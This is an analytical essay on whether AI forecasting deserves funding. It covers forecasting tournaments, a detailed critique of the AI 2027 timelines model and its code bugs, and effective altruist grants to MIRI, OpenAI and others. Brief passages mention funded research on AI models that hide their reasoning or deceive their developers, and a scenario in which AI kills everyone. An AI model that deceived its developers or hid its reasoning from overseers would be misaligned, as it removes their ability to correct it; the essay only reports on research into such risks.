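The benchmark grants are the best public example because the tournament's results bear directly on the decision. Participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and they thought those scores had little to do with their disagreements about AI's impact. Both findings are good reasons to pay for new tests. But the funder already believed in forecasting and was funding it, so the example doesn't show that forecasts can persuade anyone else.

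The confidential claims may well be true, since companies and security agencies keep their deliberations secret. Marcus offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and look at the evidence. Until someone independent examines it, a donor has only the word of people whose organisations depend on the claims.

Even proof that forecasts influenced a decision wouldn't show that the decision improved. One commenter objected that superforecasters underrate the danger from AI, so their advice could have made the companies' safety rules worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work for companies had mostly concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. Their agreement is reassuring only if both groups are right. Marcus proposed a more demanding test, in which the institute would estimate the value of each changed decision and how much its work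 had raised the chance of that change.

Rosenberg doesn't claim to have passed such a test. He says the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI has disappointed him, and the institute is still trying to identify people whose AI forecasts deserve trust. He also says the institute has had far less impact than he had hoped. He would judge it against think tanks and publishers of public data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. With billions of dollars going into AI policy, he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction on finding out whose expectations are right.

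Forecasts about AI affect what people do. Rosenberg mentions Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which shapes much of Anthropic's work, and the career advice that the charity 80,000 Hours bases on AI timelines. Both forecasts had this influence without a prediction market or a tournament. This weakens the claim that nobody uses forecasts, but it also supports Marcus, since forecasts seem to spread whether or not anyone has paid to test them. Rosenberg's best reply is that their influence is a reason to test them.

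### Platforms or decision-makers

The Swift Centre's director, a former official at the British Treasury, agrees with Marcus that forecasting has probably received too much money, but complains that nearly all of it went to platforms and research and hardly any to helping people make decisions. When the training team for 50,000 British policy officials wanted workshops on forecasting, the director couldn't find a funder. The director has an interest in this argument because the Swift Centre sells this kind of help. But most of its income comes from clients who chose to pay, which is some evidence that they find it useful.

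In the director's experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to examine, and a precise answer to a question someone else chose doesn't help them. They also don't care whether one forecaster is 2 percent more accurate than another. Numbers are useful in a meeting because they reveal disagreement. If two colleagues find their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, they can work out why before they choose a policy.

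The Founders Pledge staff member likewise knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63 and 65 percent. Two forecasts 40 points apart are far more likely to fall on opposite sides of an institution's decision threshold.

The tournament exposed a very large disagreement about AI but left it almost unchanged after four months. The method probably works better on ordinary government business, where colleagues may disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't and can quickly explain it.

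Researchers have found at least one routine use for forecasts. An economist who commented on Marcus's post collects predictions of an experiment's result beforehand and uses them to work out how many participants it needs. In the economist's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60 percent, and as few as five people were enough for much of the gain. Marcus had suggested just asking three smart people, and the economist pointed out that this is also forecasting. The economist is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. The trial would provide evidence that both sides of the dispute lack, though results on research funding may not apply well to cabinet decisions.

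### Coefficient Giving closes its Forecasting Fund

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, had already announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, in a notice added to its *Request for Proposals* on 25 February 2026. It had planned to give $8–10 million to projects using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. It would still assess the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer of them.

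The notice is two sentences long and doesn't explain the decision, so the closure is weak evidence for Marcus's view. Coefficient Giving still says its own grantmakers use forecasting. Marcus welcomed the closure but expected the organisation to keep making at least $5 million a year in forecasting grants through its other programmes. Another commenter hoped those programmes would hold forecasting projects to the same standards as the rest of their grants. A fund for AI safety, for example, could ask whether a forecast would do more for safety than another researcher would.

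The call for proposals had asked for forecasts that could guide action. It gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45 to 60 percent, which doesn't help most people decide what to do. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful because a government can choose the tax. Rosenberg likewise finds that decision-makers most often want to know how much a given safeguard would reduce a risk. Prediction markets are bad at answering this question and questions about the distant future.

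AI may soon make such forecasts much cheaper, and Rosenberg expects the cost to fall more than a hundredfold. Their accuracy is already disputed. In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, with 173 AI systems and 297 scored questions, professional forecasters stayed narrowly ahead of the AI systems. In July the institute reported that AI had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test. Dominus (2026) replied in *The Copier Line* that on questions taken from prediction markets, where the test supplies the current market price, no forecaster had reliably beaten that price, so an AI system that copied it would have done as well as any of them.

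An AI system can't copy betting odds for a question nobody has bet on, such as how a new law would affect the risk from AI. Cheaper forecasts would let an official ask hundreds of such questions, but someone would still have to work out which answers would change the decision.

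## Whether a flawed model is better than none: the dispute over AI 2027

Computer models rely on human judgement, as panels and tournaments do, because somebody has to choose their assumptions. They look more objective because anyone can inspect those assumptions and run the model again. In 2025 the scenario AI 2027 set off a long argument about how much its model added to what its authors already believed.

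### What AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month as it builds AI that speeds up AI research. By March 2027 the company's AI can do all the coding this research needs, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligent AI. The scenario has two endings, and AI kills everyone in one of them.

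Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had some standing as forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points to an essay Kokotajlo wrote before he worked at OpenAI, which now reads like a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Lifland ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme. Within weeks of the launch, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website, and the group had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views.

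AI 2027 used its authors' mode, the single most likely year, but they thought the date would probably fall later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Many readers took 2027 for the central estimate, and many missed the front-page footnote that mentioned the longer medians. Kokotajlo later explained that the group had considered moving the story back a year but decided it wasn't worth the work, because the implications would stay the same.

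### How the timelines model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario, forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extended a trend in time horizons, METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In early 2025, the best model METR had tested succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and faster from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

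AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph a great place for a forecast to start. On METR's graph, a straight line means exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Lifland gave this a 45 percent chance. He gave another 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent to growth that slows down. The model then added a few months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and sped everything up to reflect AI's growing help with research. The forecasters ran the calculation many times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges they had chosen.

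The authors preferred a second method, benchmarks and gaps. It started with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then added the time AI would need to gain each ability it still lacked, such as handling very large codebases or working without feedback. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used this method. The table gives the median dates forecast in April 2025 for the arrival of a superhuman coder.

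| Forecaster | Time horizons | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | Not used | 2032 | 2033 |

The second method gave dates five years apart because the inputs were largely guesses. The median estimates for the gaps beyond time horizons add up to 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a poor track record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply in the same post concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence.

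### A curve that reaches infinity

Titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code and published a long critique in June 2025. Much of the critique concerned the superexponential curve.

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction a. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

months. However large n gets, the total never exceeds T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 10 percent, the limit is 45 months. If the count starts in March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever it was to begin with.

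The next table shows how many months AI would need to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon (20,000 working hours) from three starting points. It leaves out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Start at 15 minutes | Start at 15 seconds | Start at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 100 | 234 |
| 5% | 51 | 61 | 84 |
| 10% | 37 | 41 | 45 |
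| 15% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

In the 10 percent row, AI that can barely do anything arrives only eight months after AI that can do a 15-minute task. When a Reddit user ran the real simulation with the nanosecond start, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The percentage in the left-hand column matters far more. Raising it from 5 to 15 percent brings the ten-year horizon forward by nearly two years. Yet in its original model, AI 2027 used exactly 10 percent in every superexponential run and gave little reason for that figure. It also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's graph showed wide error bars.

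Titotal found the arguments for the curve weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland dropped the argument. Another was that AI needs fewer new skills to go from week-long to year-long tasks than from hour-long to week-long ones. Titotal doubted this, since an amateur with tutorials can often manage a week-long coding job but a year-long project takes real experience.

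Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in full in December 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the theory links the pace to how capable AI already is. With a start of 15 seconds, the first doubling would take about 8.4 months and the curve would reach infinity after 84 months, which answers the nanosecond example. The date still depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling shortens.

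They also defended the shape of the curve, which they now think they gave too little weight. An AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. METR's researchers had made the same point. It's a good argument that growth must speed up at some stage if such AI is ever built, but it doesn't establish when or by how much.

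Lifland relied on his own experience of coding to estimate how much easier each doubling of task length gets. He judged how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without first checking what his answers would imply. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7 percent easier, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30 percent. He stressed how uncertain this was and settled on about 8 percent for the group's next model.

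METR's 11 data points are too few to settle the matter. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart, though by 2030 one curve reaches infinity and the other gives a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog.

### Mismatches between the text and the code

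The written report included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best experts in 2026. The simulation instead used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. Titotal claimed that the report had left these ranges out, but withdrew the claim when Lifland pointed to the table that listed them. The forecasters agreed that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly.

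The fitted curve also needed a ceiling, the highest score AI could ever reach. AI 2027 set it at 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the choice made little difference. But all of these values were above the target score of 1.5, so they assumed that AI would eventually pass the target, which it never would with a ceiling of 1.4. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, AI had nearly reached it already. Lifland fairly replied that the benchmark's own reference solutions score about twice as high, so the best-fitting ceiling can't be right.

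Another problem was a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed time horizons rising steeply towards 2027, on a line the model hadn't produced. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. Lifland had meant to replace the line with the model's output but ran out of time, and the code that drew it also had a bug. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander had already cited new AI results as mild support for the forecast because the results fell near this line. The authors apologised, but noted that the model's actual path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have supported the forecast more strongly.

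The model's most consequential error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which it expressed as a multiplier where 1 means no speedup. AI 2027 put the multiplier at about 1.1 in 2025, and Lifland put it at 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Titotal ran the calculation back to 2022 and got about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

The simulation had a bug in how it calculated the multiplier for AI's effect on research speed. Lifland had intended the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow by a constant ratio, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code instead applied the ratio to the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. AI therefore sped up research much too early in the simulation, which brought the median date forward by about nine months.

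Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, prompted fixes to Lifland's time-horizon model, and the authors made a few smaller ones of their own. These changes moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

### Whether to act on a weak model

Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people taking "shoddy toy models" seriously and "basing life decisions on them". Physicists expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thought the AI 2027 model had neither. Titotal advised choosing plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty about AI and avoiding anything that would go badly wrong if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

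Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, is expensive up front, and its benefits are spread over a whole career. A student who enrolls without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it won't transform the job market soon. Lifland considered a model plus intuition better than intuition alone, and he thought his group's model was among the best available because so few people had tried to build one. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let others correct it.

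He agreed with the advice to plan for uncertainty, but pointed out that the phrase is vague. If uncertainty means that general AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, there is a 1 percent chance of it arriving in the next ten. Someone who gives even a little weight to the forecasts of AI company leaders would put the chance far higher.

In *The practical value of flawed models*, Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, praised the technical criticism of AI 2027 but not its conclusion. Ma thinks most people react too little to AI, and that doing nothing is also a bet on a model, usually an unstated one in which life goes on as before. Some people who took forecasts of AI coming soon seriously were saving less or putting off having children, and Ma saw these as reasonable hedges. Ma also argued that a bright student who dropped out to work on AI safety would be fine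 even if AI came late. That is probably true, but waiting several years to have children is a riskier hedge because some people will no longer be able to have them.

Ma's point is harder to answer on governance. Someone who expects general AI within a few years might go straight into state policy or try to work with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend the next decade building expertise. A compromise could be poor in both cases, like the weaker mixed plan in the regret table. The choice then depends on the date, so even rough evidence about it is valuable, but a bad model also does more damage in governance than anywhere else.

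Ma also applies the evidence dilemma to forecasts, arguing that people who wait for better ones may act too late. But anyone with an alarming forecast can make this argument, however weak the forecast is.

One commenter on the critique argued that a bad model is not always better than none, and gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. A paper on government debt helped politicians justify austerity in Europe until other researchers found a spreadsheet error. In both cases the calculation gave a doubtful claim more authority than it deserved. Another commenter worried that talk of general AI by 2027 would worsen relations between America and China and make war more likely.

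Lifland and Ma are right that everyone has to act on some view of the future, but people who want more than a hunch have options besides this model. They could use METR's plain trend, or a collection of models that includes some in which progress stalls. A third commenter favoured such a collection and would have given AI 2027's model very little weight in it.

### Review before publicity

The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof of his long-held view that warnings of AI catastrophe need formal modelling and traditional peer review. The blogger thezvi called this absurd, arguing that titotal's critique was peer review and had worked, because the authors published their best attempt, a stranger found the mistakes, and the authors fixed them.

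A reader of thezvi's post disagreed, arguing that at a journal, an independent editor and anonymous reviewers would have demanded changes before anyone else saw the model. Most people who read AI 2027 would never see the critique, the reader said, and would assume from the pages of supplementary analysis that the authors knew what they were doing.

The order of events supports this reader's view. Titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and looked at the code only because the scenario kept spreading. In December, eight months after publication, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment." Lifland had earlier hesitated to add one, partly because he thought it would lead some readers to dismiss the forecast as useless.

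Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027, by the authors' count. But Lifland said almost none had looked at the timelines model, which took about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. He had asked the FutureSearch forecasters for estimates to put into the model but hadn't specifically asked whether its structure made sense. Nobody raised titotal's objections before publication.

Journal review might have taken a year, a delay that matters if the forecast is right. Checking 300 lines of code takes a few weeks, so the evidence dilemma hardly arises. The group eventually paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes, and could have hired someone to look for them before the launch.

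### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose much more slowly than the group had expected.

The 65 percent depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. To their credit, the authors preferred the less flattering method of averaging by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent, because they consider computing power a poorer guide to what AI can do.

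Most of the descriptive predictions also held up, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, though some were easy. One, about the written rules companies give their models, was already true when AI 2027 came out. The scenario was more clearly wrong about how close the race between companies would be. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the authors now estimate two months or less.

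The grade may be somewhat harsh. AI Futures Project explains in a comment on it that the scenario overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. The scenario came out before a METR study suggested that AI was slowing them down. Because the starting point was too high, progress during the year looks smaller than it was.

At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By then, they had also replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

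Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own dates earlier again during 2026. Lifland looked back on the forecast that August in an episode of the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026). By then, his group had published another scenario, AI 2040.

### What a right or wrong date would prove

METR's May 2026 result for Mythos, a horizon of just over three hours, appears to support the original model. The model's superexponential curve starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and reaches that length 14 months later, in May 2026. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since March 2025, but the curve matches the result closely.

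But ordinary exponential growth with the same 4.5-month doubling time reaches the same point after 16 months, and one result can't distinguish between two curves that are two months apart. In December 2028, the exponential curve gives a horizon of 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, while the other gives an infinite horizon. The Mythos result is much better evidence against the old seven-month doubling time, which would have taken until April 2027 to reach that point.

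The date a superhuman coder actually arrives won't settle much either. An arrival in August 2027 would match the original median exactly, but the corrected version of the same model gave November 2029, so the bugs would account for much of the match. The faulty version gave a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and the corrected version gave 30%, so an arrival by then would favour the faulty version by less than 2 to 1. No arrival by then would favour the corrected version by 70 to 45.

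A wrong forecast would not show that publishing it was a mistake. Even the original version gave a 45 percent chance that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. Critics could find the bug only because the authors had released the code. A private hunch would have been just as wrong, and nobody could have explained why. Whatever happens in 2027, it is fair to blame the authors for the graph and the missing disclaimer, because they could have fixed both before the launch.

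### Checks to run on a model

A decision-maker who can't judge the technical details of a model can still ask someone to enter absurd values for some of its inputs. If the forecast hardly changes, other inputs are determining it, and changing them one at a time can show which ones. The model's builders should be able to say what evidence supports each input that matters. If an input rests on someone's intuition, the decision-maker can substitute other people's intuitive estimates and see how far the forecast date shifts.

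Running the model backwards also takes little effort, and it can expose an outright error, as it did here. Passing this test proves less than failing it. After the authors fixed the bug, their superexponential curve matched the past much better, but they admitted that this was largely luck because they had never tested the curve.

It helps to compare a complicated model with a simple one. titotal calculates that METR's plain trend reaches Jurkovic's six-week horizon in 2031 and Lifland's ten-year horizon in 2035, whereas the full model predicted 2027 for both. Anyone relying on the earlier date should know which assumptions account for the difference, and should ask whether the forecasters believed in that date before they built the model. Kokotajlo has said that the scenario's date came from his own median at the time, which he had based on general arguments and a very crude early version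 of the model. Later modelling influenced him enough to move his median back by a year, but it isn't independent support for his original date.

Finally, the decision-maker should work out how large an error would change the choice. Suppose Lifland's student would skip law school if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were above 40 percent. The student would have skipped it based on the original model's estimate of 55 percent, but not based on the corrected estimate of 30 percent. A student with no model and only a vague feeling that 2027 was too soon would have gone to law school, which was the better-supported choice. The bug wouldn't have mattered for a decision with a threshold of 5 percent, such as whether to spend a weekend learning about AI.

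## How effective altruists have argued over funding AI work

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that hoped to make future AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Four years later he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, planned to make AI risk a major priority.

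### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky described the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy. He had accepted since 2007 that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and he took this to mean that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. He also thought the institute's staff overestimated their abilities, since they considered it a real possibility that they would build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

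By 2012 he had guessed that the missing counterargument was that developers would build AI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, as route-planning software does, while an agent acts on its own. If future AI consisted of tools, much of the danger would disappear.

Karnofsky later found evidence against this guess. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he found that most machine learning researchers had no interest in the subject but no concrete reason to dismiss it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed with its central worry. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against the book. Reports from a conference on AI safety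 in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the question, so he gave the experts' silence little weight.

Learning that experts hadn't refuted the case for AI risk thus removed one of Karnofsky's reasons for ignoring it, but he still had to judge the case on its merits. His view of the merits changed too. Progress in reinforcement learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and during 2015 he came to expect transformative AI sooner, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more, which was high enough for a funder willing to back projects that would probably fail.

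In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he had also become less sceptical of the effective altruism community and more hopeful about projects that can't learn from quick feedback. He acknowledges that these changes contributed to one another. He trusted the community more because it had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously because he trusted the community. Such a loop can make people more confident without new evidence. Karnofsky did have some outside evidence, from the reception of Bostrom's book, and he said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

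The institute he had criticised had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) recorded a grant to it of $3.75 million over three years, which averaged more per year than that entire budget.

### The grant to OpenAI

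In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a much larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit. In return, Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the benefit would come mainly from the partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

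Open Philanthropy's case for such a large grant depended on a conditional forecast. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away. It therefore valued a place inside a leading developer above any particular line of research.

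OpenAI did become very important, but it's less clear what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

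Critics objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI from the start, and Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, questioned its price. Later critics worried more that the grant had helped start a race to build powerful AI. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said it was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant because it had bought influence cheaply. Although nobody had measured either effect, this commenter would happily have made the race 0.001 percent faster to make OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. A critic replied that a speedup of 0.1 percent might do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse that opinion.

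The same defender thought the grant's main possible harm was that it looked like an endorsement and encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI. The defender guessed that these employees had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner, but that most of them would have worked there without the grant.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment over four years, and another commenter thought this had made the grant worthwhile. But if OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate one reply cited for training, that amount would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of the total by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

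In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Karnofsky said that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. People who have talked to those involved say he pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal agreements prevent them from giving details. A list of decisions he changed would be much better evidence than the arguments about fractions of a percent.

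None of these later events shows by itself that the grant was a bad decision in 2017, but one weakness was visible at the time. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had also consulted other organisations, but some of the people best placed to warn it about OpenAI had personal reasons to think well of the lab.

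### Probabilities that would have changed a funder's plans

Few funders say in advance what forecast would make them spend differently. The Future Fund did in 2022, when it offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one of the entries, reports that the fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if someone builds AGI. The fund would have considered a move to 7 or 35 percent a major change, and a move to 3 percent would have meant a major shift of direction.

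Bates, who wrote the entry and has a background in health economics, based the 1.6 percent estimate on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each one was. The table gives their average answer for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Average answer |
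|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
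| All six happen | 18.7% |

The last row is the product of the averages, and it is close to the fund's own estimate. Bates objected that averages hide how much people disagree about each step, and instead treated each step as a range of possible probabilities and combined them in different ways. Most combinations gave a low risk, because one low probability makes the whole product low.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half the experts put the probability at 1 percent and half at 99 percent. The average answer is 50 percent for each step, which gives a 25 percent risk overall. But three quarters of the possible combinations of answers give a risk of 1 percent or less. Half give 1 percent, a quarter give 0.01 percent, and the remaining quarter give 98 percent.

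The average over all four combinations is still 25 percent. Similarly, if the six steps in the survey are independent, the average over all combinations stays at about 18.7 percent. Bates's 1.6 percent describes a typical combination. The distinction would have mattered to the Future Fund. An estimate below 3 percent would have changed its direction, but 18.7 percent is well within the range that would not have. A funder that weighs expected losses needs the average, so Bates's calculation gave the fund little reason to spend less.

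It gave the fund a better reason to spend differently. If the risk is probably tiny but could be very high, it is very useful to find out which. Bates wanted funders to spend less effort on when AI will arrive and more on questions such as whether alignment will be easy. Bates also expected most of the cost-effective work on AI risk to remain cost-effective at the lower figure.

The Future Fund could not act on any of this because its money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, while the contest was still open. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement contest in 2023 and gave Bates's essay one of its third prizes. This time the prizes were fixed sums, and Open Philanthropy didn't name probabilities that would change its spending. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a winning essay should have led to different grants.

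### Which grants depend on AGI coming soon

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a possible AI bubble argued that nobody could justify spending based on the assumption that AGI was near. According to the post, there were at least five proposed routes to AGI, and research on today's models was relevant to at most one of them. The post also argued that if scientists learn in ten years how AGI will really work, a $1 million grant made then might teach them more about safety than spending Dustin Moskovitz's entire fortune would today. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money.

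A professional forecaster responded by looking up Coefficient Giving's seven latest grants for AI safety and governance, and described five of them. Those five funded new ways to test AI for dangerous abilities, workshops for people entering the field, a conference workshop on governance, a research centre on AI governance, and a university study of whether AI models hide their reasoning. The forecaster asked whether the author thought the grants were good or bad. The author replied that few if any would help with AGI, and wasn't sure Coefficient Giving would have funded any of them if it weren't worried about AGI.

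That last point concerns the funder's motives, but a test for dangerous abilities can be useful even if a mistaken forecast led someone to fund it. The author's claim about waiting is more serious, because work that is useful today may still be a better use of money in ten years.

But the claim holds only if AGI is far away. The author put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05 percent, but also maintained that nobody can forecast it. When the forecaster asked about this, the author agreed that the figure was a guess with very little value. If nobody can forecast AGI, it could arrive before the better-informed grants are made, so waiting is also risky.

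Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes four much larger grants that the forecaster's test also applies to. The last column is a rough judgement based on what each grant pays for.

| Grant | Purpose | Value if AGI is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, $68 million over three years | Data on AI progress, tests of AI models and research on the economics of AI | High, because people need this information however fast AI improves |
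| Redwood Research, over $70 million over two years | Research on controlling AI systems that might deceive their developers | Moderate, because it helps with today's AI agents but may become outdated |
| Resolution, $160 million | A new organisation for rigorous alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving | Uncertain, because its methods may not work on later systems |
| Institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, $10 million | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety | Moderate, if they stay in the field or prove results that last |

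All four could do some good even if AGI is far off, but the size of the grants is harder to justify then. Coefficient Giving is increasing Epoch AI's annual funding by a factor of more than two and a half. A funder with decades could let these organisations grow slowly and give more to the ones that did well. The forecaster's test shows that the subjects of the grants make sense under many forecasts, but it doesn't test the amounts.

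### A billion dollars in a year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Five months earlier, in March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that would need large sums only later.

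One reason for the increase is that the head of the programme now expects transformative AI sooner, because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had changed his view in a similar way. He had half expected progress to slow down each year, but it hadn't. He noted in his letter that financial bubbles also form when people extend trends like this. All this evidence is about how fast AI is progressing, not whether the grants will reduce the danger.

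The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Organisations will then be ready to use the new donors' money well, but those that have grown quickly may depend on Coefficient Giving to survive if the donors don't appear.

Coefficient Giving says it is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive and thinks most of its work is worth doing even if that takes a long time. It is plausible that this is true of the four grants in the table. It also says it will keep turning down good proposals and cares more about impact than about moving money.

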